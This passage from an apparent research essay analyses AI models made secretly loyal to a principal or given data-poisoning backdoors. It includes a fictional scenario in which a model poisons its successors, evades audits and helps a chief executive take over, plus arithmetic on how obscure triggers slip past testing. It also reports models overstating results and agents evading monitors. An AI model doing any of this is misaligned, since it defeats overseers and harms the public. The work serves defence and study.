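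Banerjee splits the first condition into two requirements. The model has to understand what its principal wants, which Banerjee expects current models can do or soon will. Training also has to produce that goal and not a broader one. Banerjee sees little evidence so far that the second requirement will stop attackers.

Banerjee compares how well a loyal AI and a human sleeper agent could conceal themselves. A spy can think in private, keep secret notes and meet accomplices, whereas an AI's developers can read much of its written reasoning and can prevent it from communicating unmonitored. Banerjee likens the AI's position to that of a spy who spends every day wired to a brain scanner while a team watches for suspicious thoughts. Developers have this advantage only while the AI does its important thinking where people can read it, and Banerjee expects monitoring to get harder as models become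 more intelligent.

For the third condition, Banerjee names three abilities and believes that any one of them would be enough to make catastrophe possible:

- **Automated AI research.** The AI can train its successors and pass on its loyalty without further help from the attacker. Banerjee expects this to come first.
- **Superhuman persuasion.** The AI can convince its overseers that it has no secret loyalty, or that having one is acceptable. Banerjee calls this one fairly speculative.
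- **Physical control.** The AI can direct robots or other machines, which could give its principal an army. Banerjee doesn't find this speculative but thinks it may take a long time.

Automated research probably wouldn't be enough by itself. It gives the loyalty a way to spread and may produce much more capable systems, but the loyal researchers would still need persuasion, hacking or weapons to turn their position in a company into political power. Automated research matters so much because it could supply those abilities and would preserve the loyalty until they arrived.

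Banerjee expects attackers to wait until research is automated before they install a loyalty. A loyalty installed earlier would have to survive several generations of human-built models, and its principal would gain little in the meantime. Installing one is also technically difficult, so a researcher probably couldn't do it alone but could tell an automated researcher to do it.

Waiting is also risky for the attacker, because an employee might lose access or the company might improve its security. So this argument applies best to people who expect to keep their positions, such as chief executives, and to states that can replace an agent who gets caught. Defenders can also use it to estimate roughly when they need to be ready, although they would be unwise to rely on every attacker being patient.

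### How close AI is to automating AI research

The best public figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate as one of several that would let outsiders see how fast AI is building its own successors.

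In *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains that "leading" refers to the level below full autonomy on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At that level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, messages and documents for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind of task was, so the estimate depends on Claude's judgement of Claude's work. None of the work was rated fully autonomous.

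METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI help accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

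The speedup came mainly from AI helping human researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, AI by itself couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but concludes that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

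*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent something new. Epoch asked them to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated the results.

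Epoch AI also gave six models some of its staff's real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

These results are reassuring about some steps in the chain but not others. A model could pass on a loyalty using known training methods, provided it avoided attention and worked on the parts of development that shape how the next model behaves. It could write much of its successor's post-training data years before it could run a laboratory. The weak results on invention are more relevant to how soon AI could improve itself enough to overpower a government.

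The number of people watching also matters. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). An automated system screens each action before it runs, and it blocked about one in 47,000. According to IT之家, another system reviews completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to people. Automated monitoring is probably the only practical way to watch so many agents, but if a loyal model could fool or disable the monitors, very few people would be in a position to notice.

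Agents inside AI companies may already be able to work unobserved on a small scale. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). For a loyalty to spread through a whole company, agents would need to be able to do this and much more.

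Several earlier statements about what AI lacks are now out of date:

- In April 2025, Forethought's authors wrote that AI was too limited to help significantly with a coup. That is no longer a safe description of hacking, which is on their list of useful abilities, now that OpenAI's Astra is so good at it.
- The same authors called the deception that developers could train into models basic and easy to discover, and in January 2026 Davidson still thought that audits of a model's outputs could probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's model organisms count against both statements.
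- Banerjee and Aarne's judgement that models lacked the agency to scheme for an attacker is hard to maintain after the deception in AISI's July tests.

Davidson also wrote in January that data poisoning could be truly catastrophic only when AI was "much more capable than today". That may still be right, but models have changed a lot since then. Two of the claims about missing abilities still hold at the end of 2026. No AI runs AI research without people, and armies haven't replaced their soldiers with robots.

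### A chief executive who takes over

The AI Futures Project has written a scenario in which a secret loyalty leads to a takeover. It uses the timeline of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI progress becomes extremely fast during 2027.

In a fictional scenario set in July 2027, the company OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that are better than any human programmer. Its chief executive expects the government to soon realize what is happening and take control. The chief executive has private access to a helpful-only copy of Agent-3, the company's main model, and nobody monitors or records their conversations. They discuss whether Agent-3 could secretly make the company's future models loyal to the chief executive. Agent-3 thinks it could, if someone switched off certain monitors and gave it access to some databases and computers.

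The chief executive already has most of the necessary permissions. After Chinese spies are discovered at the company, a few compliant employees grant the rest, believing they are helping a confidential investigation. In August, copies of Agent-3 train the company's models on a corrupted dataset. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's published rules, but its real goal is to serve the chief executive.

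The government then sets up an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but Agent-4 is already loyal and makes sure that its successor, Agent-5, is too. In early 2028 Agent-5 helps persuade the government to merge the rival American AI projects into OpenBrain's. The other companies' leaders are suspicious and insist on an audit, but Agent-5 passes it by recognising the tests and hacking the auditors' equipment.

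By the end of 2028, Agent-5 works across the economy, the government and the armed forces. It hides flaws in the code for autonomous weapons, promotes flattering stories about the chief executive on social media, and secretly gives rivals worse help. The chief executive could now order a coup but doesn't need one. A friendly president takes office, the chief executive replaces the president's advisers with loyalists, and the elected government gradually becomes ceremonial.

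The scenario makes four assumptions: developers have learned to give AI the goals they want, they can't reliably check what goals an AI has, one company is well ahead of all the others, and its chief executive wants power badly enough to seize it. The group admits that the first two are in tension, as are Banerjee's two assumptions about secret loyalties. The chief executive would have to trust Agent-5 on very little evidence. To everybody else, an AI that served the chief executive would look the same as one that was using the chief executive and planned to take over later. The group hopes this might deter some people from trying.

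The assumption that one company leads AI development doesn't hold for 2026. In November, the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came from different companies. That could change if one company automated its research first and pulled ahead. While different companies have comparable models, a government that suspected one company's model could check it with another company's.

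The chief executive in the scenario still needs a few employees to grant access, and any of them could ask why an investigation into spies requires switching off the monitors. The plan is most likely to fail at this point, before anything irreversible has happened. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent such a takeover, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from having the wrong goals. It recommends oversight that no employee, including the chief executive, can switch off, and rules that apply to the models a company uses internally.

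### How likely such a takeover is

If AI doesn't take over for itself, members of the AI Futures Project put the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%. Someone who thought an AI takeover was 50% likely would halve those figures, to between 1% and 10% overall. The probability is higher if it includes small groups as well as individuals.

The range shows how far apart the team's guesses are, and it doesn't come from a calculation like Carlsmith's. It also includes takeovers that involve no secret loyalty, such as a chief executive writing a preference for the company's leader into the model's published rules, or keeping the best AI from everyone else. So the particular chain in the scenario must be less likely than the range suggests, and the group gives no separate figure for it.

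Davidson has called AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. Part of Davidson's reason is that one person ruling the world might be even worse than AI ruling it, though Davidson would still think the problem worth working on if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad.

### Who has to act, and what could stop it

The table below puts the same four questions to the secret-loyalty chain as to the chain for a self-interested AI.

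| Link | Who has to act | What the AI must be able to do | What could reveal the tampering | Would discovery end the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone installs the loyalty | An executive, another insider or a foreign state | Understand the principal's goal, and probably help with the training | Access records, messages to the AI, an employee who asks questions | Yes, if the company goes back to a clean model |
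| The model hides it | Staff who test and approve the model | Recognise tests and keep its reasoning out of sight | An audit, or a slip in its written reasoning | Yes, if the company stops using the model |
| The model passes it on | Managers who leave research to AI | Do much of the research and get past the monitors | Records of training data, or checks by another company's AI | Only if the company finds every affected model |
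| Armies, ministries and businesses adopt the loyal models | Officials and customers | Outperform the alternatives and pass their tests | Inspection of the code, or advice that keeps favouring one person | Partly, because they would have to replace systems they rely on |
| The models take power for the principal | The principal, who may have to give an order | Control enough force, or enough of politics | The coup itself, unless it is very gradual | Only if enough people and machines resist |
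| The principal's power becomes permanent | Nobody manages to reverse it | Replace the soldiers, officials and workers who could resist | Probably everyone knows by now | No |

Discovering a loyal model helps much less at the third link, once the model has helped build others. If a company finds the model before it has done any research, the company can delete it and retrain. If the model has been helping to build other models for a year, the company has to work out which of them it influenced, and through which data, code and tests. The company would normally use its own AI for an investigation of that size, but to trust the results, it would need a model from before the tampering or from another company.

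## What changes when the AI serves a principal

The path to catastrophe differs between a loyal AI and a self-interested one mainly in how the AI got its goal and who else wants it to succeed. Some of these differences make a loyal AI more dangerous, while others give defenders opportunities they wouldn't have against a self-interested one.

### Where the goal came from, and what it is

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* sorts the hidden goals that might make an AI scheme by origin and content. Either somebody inserted the goal or it emerged from training by accident, and the goal is either loyalty to a particular principal or something else.

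| | Loyalty to a principal | Some other goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody inserted it | An employee tampers with post-training data to make the model loyal to that employee | An extremist poisons pre-training data to spread an ideology |
| It arose by accident | A badly designed reward makes the model loyal to the chief executive | Training gives the model a drive to preserve itself |

Writers on the subject tend to assume that inserted goals are loyalties and accidental ones aren't. According to the essay, this is usually right, but whether a goal was inserted and whether it is a loyalty are separate questions that matter for different reasons. If somebody inserted the goal, there is an attacker to block, deter or catch. The content of the goal affects how the AI then behaves.

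A model could plausibly become loyal to someone by accident. If it already knows which company made it, "serve my makers" might be a simple goal for it to learn, and its training data is full of people and fictional characters who are loyal to their creators. Pleasing the chief executive might also earn high rewards in training, and Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's views may be a mild case of this.

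Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* and Banerjee's *Secretly loyal AIs* both define secret loyalties in a way that excludes accidental ones. That is reasonable for studying attacks, but a company that only guarded its training data against tampering would miss an accidental loyalty.

Accidental loyalties are probably less dangerous, because they don't come with a principal who has planned a coup. A chief executive who discovered one would be more likely to report it and have it fixed. The essay gives an uncertain estimate that "probably at least two" heads of AI companies would side with the model instead. If accidental loyalties were common, they would also make deliberate ones easier to explain away. An employee whose name turned up in an audit could call the loyalty a quirk of training, or say that transcripts from a model organism had leaked into the data. Either excuse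 would be harder to believe if the loyalty seemed designed to escape detection.

### What a loyal AI gains

The standard example of an AI with a strange goal of its own is one that wants to maximise paperclips. Nobody else wants that, so it has to trick people into helping or offer them something they do want in return. A loyal AI shares its goal with a person or organisation that may already have money, staff, lawyers and the authority to give orders. The agent in AISI's tests had to invent people to put pressure on a maintainer, and still failed. An AI loyal to a chief executive could suggest that the chief executive order a change to the code, and most employees would probably comply.

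The principal may also have installed the same loyalty in other models, which could then work together. But the people involved can give the plan away, since investigators can read a chief executive's messages or question an accomplice. A self-interested AI might have no human accomplice.

The attacker's intelligence is a second advantage. Ordinary training doesn't tailor a model to the tests it will face afterwards, but an attacker may know exactly what those tests are and can keep adjusting the model until it passes. According to the essay, an attacker could prepare the poisoned data on rented computers that the company never sees. An attacker who can edit the weights directly could make changes unlike anything that ordinary training produces, such as a backdoor hidden with cryptography or an alteration that makes later training largely ineffective.

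On the AXRP podcast, Davidson said he strongly expected secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems could scheme successfully on their own. An AI that scheming on its own has to work out, without practice, how to pass every test and when to act. An attacker with a million copies of a very capable AI could have them study the problem for as long as it took, then train the model on what they learned. Davidson compared this to the difference between what one person can work out in a few seconds and what a large civilisation can discover through organised research.

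The argument is persuasive when attackers have that much AI, and those attackers are mostly insiders at leading companies. The gap may also be smaller than it looked when Davidson made the comparison, because the agent in AISI's tests edited its own record without coaching after somebody challenged it.

When an AI serves a person who already wants power, the danger also doesn't depend on a wish to rule arising by accident in training, which is the weakest step in the argument about self-interested AI. Davidson considers AI-enabled coups more worrying than AI-enabled terrorism, partly because hardly anyone wants everybody dead, while a great many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI by default.

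A goal that people already understand should be easier to install than one nobody can describe. The essay points out that an inserted goal comes with ready-made concepts, so the AI has less need to examine its own drives to work out what it wants. But "advance the principal's interests" is still a confusing instruction. The AI has to decide whether to obey the principal's orders or promote their deeper values, and what to do when the principal wants two incompatible things. The principal may also change their mind. If a chief executive installs a loyalty and decides against the plan a year later, an AI loyal to the executive as they were at installation will carry on anyway.

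### What holds a loyal AI back

An AI that follows its principal's changing wishes has to know when the principal is speaking. It might expect a password, ask something only the principal would know, or recognise the principal's writing style. Defenders could exploit any of these methods by impersonating the principal and watching what the AI does. They might also edit its written reasoning, or train it on invented documents, so that it believes the principal has made contact.

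This trap works best against a model that waits for its principal's orders before acting. An AI instructed to pass its loyalty to the next model needs no further messages for years, and an AI loyal to a head of state could learn a good deal about that person's wishes from the news.

A loyal AI also can't use every method open to a paperclip-maximiser. Its principal has to stay alive and able to form preferences, and will usually care about family, friends and a reputation, none of which would survive the destruction of the world. Even a ruthless principal will object to some methods. According to the essay, this rules out killing all humans for a loyal AI, but not for one that wants paperclips.

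Extinction is less likely when an AI serves a principal, because someone who wants to rule a country needs it to exist and would probably want people in it. This gives much less protection against a coup, since the AI could preserve its principal's world and still end elections.

If the principal doesn't want to rule and would be horrified by a coup, a loyal AI should avoid staging one, because it cares only about advancing the principal's interests. The essay illustrates this with a principal who cares about animal welfare. A loyal AI helps animals because the principal wants it to, and would lose interest in them if the principal did. An AI that cares about animals for their own sake doesn't count as loyal.

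That depends on the training having worked precisely. An attacker who rewards a model for making the principal richer and more influential might get an AI that wants the principal to win, whatever the principal would think of the methods. The argument about instrumental convergence applies again, and so does Thorstad's objection about robbing banks. A secret loyalty leads to a takeover only if the principal is ambitious enough to want one, or if the AI mistakenly thinks so.

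People who are careful to obey the law seldom install secret loyalties in AI systems, so attackers will be more ambitious than the general population. Many might still want much less than control of a country. A company might want the AI to recommend its products, and an intelligence service might want to read a rival's plans. Nobody knows what share of attackers would want to rule, and Banerjee's chain of reasoning is clear only for those who do.

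### When the AI betrays its principal

To succeed, an attacker must install one particular goal in the AI, which requires solving a version of the alignment problem. If that problem is very hard, most attempts will produce an AI with a different goal. The attacker and the defender can then both lose, because the attacker hands power to an AI that only seems loyal.

Davidson described a scenario in which a president believes that the military's AI is loyal and gives it control of the robot army. The coup succeeds, but the AI has its own goals and later removes the president, who has unknowingly prepared the way for an AI takeover. The citizens lose their democracy whether or not the AI is loyal. So the difficulty of alignment protects the public only if something visibly goes wrong before the handover, because a later failure of loyalty only changes who ends up in charge.

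Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, hoped that fear of betrayal would deter people from building secretly loyal AIs. Anyone who builds one has proved that an AI can hide its goals, and ought to wonder what else it is hiding. Filan argued that the heads of AI companies seem to have pleasant lives, so even if one of them were 95% sure of the AI, a 5% chance of hastening disaster would be a bad bet.

Davidson wasn't convinced, because a model's ability to deceive doesn't show that it wants to deceive the company that made it. The model may be able to pass only the tests the company taught it to pass, in which case the company could check it with a harder test it had never seen. Davidson also said that a company worried about misalignment might release its model anyway, accepting a risk of perhaps 5% or 0.5%, and that adding a loyalty might not raise that risk by much. Filan replied that a coup requires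 more than adding a loyalty, since the plotter also has to spread the AI faster and give it more power than the company otherwise would. Davidson called this a good point that offers some hope, at least with companies that take misalignment seriously.

The essay expects less from deterrence of this kind, because its author thinks many attackers might accept a 90% risk of AI takeover in exchange for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. It gives no evidence that such people are common, but simple arithmetic shows how much they would have to value ruling. Suppose an attacker's present life is worth 1 to them and losing everything to the AI is worth 0. If the AI has a 95% chance of being loyal, the gamble is worth taking once ruling is worth more than about 1.05. At a 10% chance, ruling has to be worth more than 10. It seems unlikely to be worth that much to a billionaire with an agreeable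 life. It may be to a dictator who expects to be overthrown, or to a chief executive who believes a rival's AI will take over anyway, because both have less to lose.

Finnveden argues that measures that stop people from attempting coups should also prevent some AI takeovers, because a would-be dictator who hands power to a misaligned AI gives it a perfect opportunity to take over.

The AI might also serve a principal temporarily, as part of a deal. A comment on the essay describes a chief executive who makes a deal with a scheming model, which then acts as a secretly loyal AI would for an agreed period or until some condition is met. Because nobody trained the model to be loyal, an audit of its dispositions might find only its original goals. The chief executive would depend on the model having a reason to keep its promise once the model no longer needed help.

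### Five reasons loyalties may be easier to stop

In the follow-up to the post that ranks secret loyalties first, Banerjee argues that defending against them is strictly easier than defending against misalignment, meaning goals that training produces by accident. "Strictly" is hard to justify, since an attacker, unlike a training process, deliberately tries to beat a company's tests. Banerjee's five reasons still show that attackers face problems that don't arise when misalignment is accidental.

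**Defenders may be able to detect a loyalty by studying how attackers install it.** If defenders know or can guess the attacker's procedure, they can run it themselves, study the marks it leaves on a model and search for those marks in other models. Any test that an attacker uses to confirm the loyalty might also help defenders. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, meaning that such a method could exist but may well not. Attackers can also learn from defenders' methods. Davidson noted on AXRP that a team that can read the alignment researchers' code can train a model to pass their tests, and therefore recommended keeping the two groups apart. Whichever side sees the other's methods first has the advantage, and an executive is well placed to see the defenders' methods.

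**Defenders can watch people instead of AI.** An attacker who gets automated researchers to install the loyalty, as Banerjee expects, still has to tell them what to do, probably in ordinary and fairly specific language. Reading messages from people should be much easier than checking the work of an AI that is smarter than its overseers. This helps only if somebody records the messages, and senior leaders may be able to prevent that. A human researcher could also disguise the request as a harmless experiment, since safety researchers build secretly loyal models for study. And once the loyal AI is training its own successors, there may be no more messages to read.

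If somebody has made Claude loyal to a particular person, the models from OpenAI and Google probably aren't loyal to that person too. A government could give all three models the same tasks and investigate where their answers disagree. This comparison is less useful for detecting misalignment, because if alignment is very hard, every company may fail at it.

The check fails if one attacker has compromised every company's AI, which poisoned text on the public web could conceivably do. It also fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can understand what its AI is doing. Banerjee thinks such a lead is more likely than not, because AI may speed up its own development. The leading companies are evenly matched for now, but they might not be by the time a loyal AI could take over a country, when the check would matter most.

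**Catching an attacker makes the next attempt harder.** If a company traces a loyalty to a researcher, it can fire the researcher and retrain the model with more confidence. If it catches a misaligned model instead, the next training run may produce another, because the cause is still there. Banerjee concedes that catching the attacker helps less against states, which have skilled hackers and are difficult to prosecute or keep out of a network. Whoever benefits from the loyalty may not have planted it. A model that favours a famous chief executive could be the executive's work, an accident, or someone else's attempt to frame the executive, so a board would need better evidence than the model's behaviour before it acted.

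The prospect of punishment may matter more than the punishment itself. Banerjee wants installing a secret loyalty to be difficult enough, and the consequences severe enough, that a rational person wouldn't try. Davidson has pointed out that the evidence could last a long time. If a company stores an old model, somebody might test it with a new method five years later and discover the loyalty. To prevent this, an attacker would have to delete or lock away every copy without raising suspicion. The risk of discovery should discourage people who expect to be ordinary employees in five years more than somebody who expects to be in charge by then. It doesn't affect a president who openly demands that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, since there is no secret to discover.

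**There are few plausible principals.** An accidental goal could be almost anything, but a principal must be someone who could benefit from an AI's loyalty and get it installed. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, officials in the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to training would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority principals. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also calls specific principals a "distinct but tractable defensive foothold".

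The essay suggests that an auditor pose as each candidate in turn and ask the model for harmful help, to see whether it complies more often for one of them. The auditor could also give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "my secret loyalty is to", and measure how likely it is to continue with each candidate's name. Or the auditor could look inside the model for signs that it represents one person as an authority.

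A competent attacker would train the model to pass these obvious tests, as the essay acknowledges. The attacker could also choose a principal who isn't on the list, such as a relative, or make the AI loyal to an office instead of a person. Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of innocent names, checking 25 will usually flag none, but checking 2,000 will flag about 20. Even knowing the principal's name may not be enough. Lamerton and Roger's auditors did better once they knew whom their models served, but they still missed the loyalty most of the time.

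All five advantages are weakest against the head of a company that is well ahead of its competitors. That person can see the tests, avoid the logs and influence any investigation, and no outside model is good enough to check the work. Banerjee's case is much stronger when the threat is a lone employee or a foreign spy at one of several evenly matched companies.

### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

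How the two threats rank also depends on how bad each outcome would be. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson compared the outcomes and leaned towards thinking that rule by an AI would be less bad.

Davidson expects the average AI to have better values than the average person. People fall well short of their own moral standards, partly because selfishness was often advantageous during human evolution and still is. Developers reward AI for being kind and honest, and they can watch it far more closely than any society watches its members.

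But the average AI doesn't seize power. If the values of AI systems vary more than those of people, the AI that does seize power could be worse than its human counterpart. Suppose people's values score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems' values score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 3, where higher scores are better and both groups follow a bell curve. If only those who score below −1 would take over, the people in that group would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8.

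Davidson thinks this picture overstates the danger from AI, because whether someone seizes power depends less on how kind their aims are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. If an AI took over, its developers would have failed to make it accept human control, but they might still have had more success in giving it decent aims.

The same selection applies to people, and Davidson expects it to be severe. Someone prepared to take over the world is unusually likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Human rulers can also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI. But rulers often behave badly because they need to frighten rivals or reward supporters, and a ruler with unlimited wealth and nothing to fear would have less reason to do so and could be generous while giving up almost nothing.

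Davidson gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI capable of taking over would probably be too intelligent to make the enormous mistakes that a human ruler might. This advantage matters less if the human ruler is a principal with a loyal AI, since the principal could take the AI's advice.

When Davidson posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that AI is much more likely to cause human extinction. The reader argued that hardly any competent person wants extinction, whereas an AI that escaped its developers' control could have almost any goal. A second reader replied that no one has ever had enough power to test this, because past conquerors needed other people. If Hitler had been able to replace anyone on Earth at will, the second reader thought, he might plausibly have killed more than 95% of humanity. The first reader answered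 that even then the survivors might one day build something better, and that most human desires, including the desire to be feared, require other humans. The second reader expected a dictator to find AI companions just as satisfying.

Their disagreement depends partly on how hard alignment is. A commenter in the same discussion thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because an AI that took over would then be less likely to share any human values. The commenter also expected companies to rely more on rewards for completing tasks, which would make alignment harder. Davidson shares some of this concern, writing that an AI trained mainly on such rewards might learn to love progress, tidy code and efficient use of resources, and fill the future with things that matter to nobody.

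Later events somewhat support the commenter's concern. Davidson described the models of early 2025 as "really nice and ethical", but the agents in AISI's tests were less so when a difficult task gave them a reason to deceive. The tests still provide little evidence about what an AI would do if it ruled the world, and which ruler would be worse remains an open question.

Supporting a human coup as the lesser evil would be a mistake. If rule by a person would destroy a tenth of the future's value and rule by an AI would destroy all of it, someone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10% might welcome a coup that ruled one out. But most people would oppose the plotter, so the plotter couldn't rely on them to help oversee the AI and would have to trust it with enough power to seize a country. If the AI then handed over the country as promised, it was probably aligned well enough that an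 AI takeover had been unlikely even without the coup.

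## Whether a basic backdoor could end in catastrophe

A basic backdoor can work in a fairly unintelligent model. The model doesn't need to understand what anybody wants or judge when it is safe to act, because the attacker has already chosen the trigger and the response. Banerjee's story about a compromised coding agent in 2028 describes in detail how such a backdoor might harm a whole country, though Banerjee doubts it would work as told.

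The attackers in the story mainly gain scale. Banerjee imagines that Chinese intelligence has spent billions finding flaws in American software and planting its own. Each system took separate work, and defenders often patched a flaw before anyone could use it. Once a handful of coding agents write nearly all new code, the attackers can reach the whole economy by tampering with one agent. That agent adds the kinds of bugs that programmers introduce by accident, such as a login check that fails in an unusual case, and it does so rarely enough that its error rate still looks normal.

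The story covers little of what the attackers do after they gain control of financial, military and industrial systems. To cause a catastrophe, they would have to do something enormous with that control. They might wait for a war and then shut down power grids and military supply systems at the same time. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes this use of poisoning in general terms, as an effect that an attacker prepares in advance and that stays dormant until a crisis. A blackout lasting months could kill enough people to count as a catastrophe by itself, but the attackers would have to keep defeating repairs throughout. Without deaths on that scale, the attack would lead to catastrophe only if an army or a new government used the disorder to gain lasting power.

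### Reach against concealment

Banerjee is doubtful mainly because the agent's trigger, American code, would probably appear in testing. A meaningless variable name such as "var_47" would hardly ever appear in testing, but a backdoor triggered by it would affect only the few codebases that contained it.

This trade-off is steep. Suppose the trigger occurs in a fraction f of the tasks people give the agent, and the company runs n tests that resemble those tasks. A single test misses the trigger with probability 1 − f, so all n tests miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for 10,000 tests, along with how often the backdoor would fire in a billion tasks after release.

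| How often the trigger occurs | Chance of passing 10,000 tests | Chance of passing if testers recognise only 1% of the harm | Times it fires in a billion tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.90 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1,000 |

If testers recognise the harm whenever they see it, a trigger that occurs in one task in a thousand has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through testing. A trigger that occurs in one task in a million almost always gets through, and it still fires a thousand times in a billion tasks. So an obscure trigger can reach more systems than Banerjee's example suggests. But unless the attacker can choose where it fires, many of those thousand bugs will be in software that nobody wants to attack.

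The 2028 attackers try to make the harm hard to recognise by planting bugs that look like the mistakes coding agents make anyway. Suppose half the test tasks involve American code, the agent adds a bug to 1% of those, and testers recognise 1% of the planted bugs as suspicious. The backdoor then has about a 61% chance of getting through 10,000 tests undetected, even though its trigger appears in half of them.

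Testers could do better by counting errors. If the agent makes a security mistake in 5% of tasks on foreign code and 6% of tasks on American code, about 8,000 tasks of each kind would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. But they would first have to think of sorting the results by country. Banerjee's doubt therefore seems justified for a company that looks for such patterns, and less so for one that only reads the agent's code to see whether it works.

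The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which an attacker can try to prevent. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of American code together with the name of a particular company. If that name never appears in the tests, they won't set off the backdoor, however many are run.

Banerjee suggests a way to find triggers that nobody has guessed. A company with a tamper-proof record of its training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. The poisoned examples should contain the trigger, so they would set off the backdoor. This would take a lot of computing. The company might also need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for, but Banerjee thinks that might be manageable, since only a few sorts are truly dangerous. The method could miss a trigger that the model learned by generalising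 from other examples, because that trigger might not appear in the data.

### An attacker who can plant the trigger

An attacker can partly escape the trade-off by choosing an obscure phrase as the trigger and planting it where they want the backdoor to activate. Banerjee and Aarne suppose that Chinese intelligence has insiders at tens or hundreds of Western companies and agencies. An insider would add the phrase to a few files, and the coding agent would start writing flawed code when it read them. Banerjee finds this more worrying than the version in which all American code sets off the backdoor.

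The attacker can still only reach places where somebody can plant the phrase. An insider who can edit an organisation's code could also add a bug without AI. The backdoor has some advantages over this. A reviewer is less likely to question an odd variable name than a faulty login check, and the agent can keep adding bugs as long as the name stays in the file. Anyone who finds a bug will probably blame the AI. These advantages would help a spy, but they don't obviously make a catastrophe more likely.

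An agent that reads email or web pages would be easier to reach, because outsiders can send it text. As companies give agents more to read, attackers will need fewer insiders, and the trade-off will protect the public less.

### What the attacker can't change later

The attacker sets a basic backdoor's behaviour before knowing how people will use the model. The 2028 agent can't switch to a different sort of bug when a bank introduces stricter code review. Its makers also get no report of where the bugs are, so they have to find them in other people's software, much of it private, before the owners or rival hackers do.

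Discovering a basic backdoor also helps more than discovering a loyalty that has spread to later models. Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a standard backdoor can do harm only through the model that contains it, and only while that model is in use. Flawed code would outlast the 2028 agent, but it wouldn't produce more flawed code. Repair might also be faster than in Banerjee's story, because defenders could check the nine months of suspect code with a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra, provided they trusted that model.

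| Link | Who has to act | What the AI must be able to do | What could reveal the tampering | Would discovery end the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers install the backdoor | A state or an insider | Learn to connect a trigger with a behaviour | Data filters or access records | Yes, if the company retrains the model |
| The model passes its tests | Staff who approve its release | Behave normally without the trigger | A test that contains the trigger, or a count of errors | Yes, if the company holds the model back |
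| The trigger reaches useful targets | Attackers or their insiders | Recognise the trigger | Somebody who asks about an odd phrase | Mostly, if the company blocks the phrase or withdraws the model |
| The bugs let attackers in | Hackers who find and use them | Nothing more | Intrusion alerts | Only once owners repair their systems |
| Attackers turn access into lasting power or mass harm | A government, an army or a terrorist group | Nothing more | The attack itself | Only if the victims recover quickly |

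The coding agent has finished its part by the time the hackers get in. People or other AI systems have to do the rest, so this chain works best for an attacker that is already powerful, such as a large state. A loyal AI, by contrast, could keep working for its principal through all the later steps.

### What compromised software has done so far

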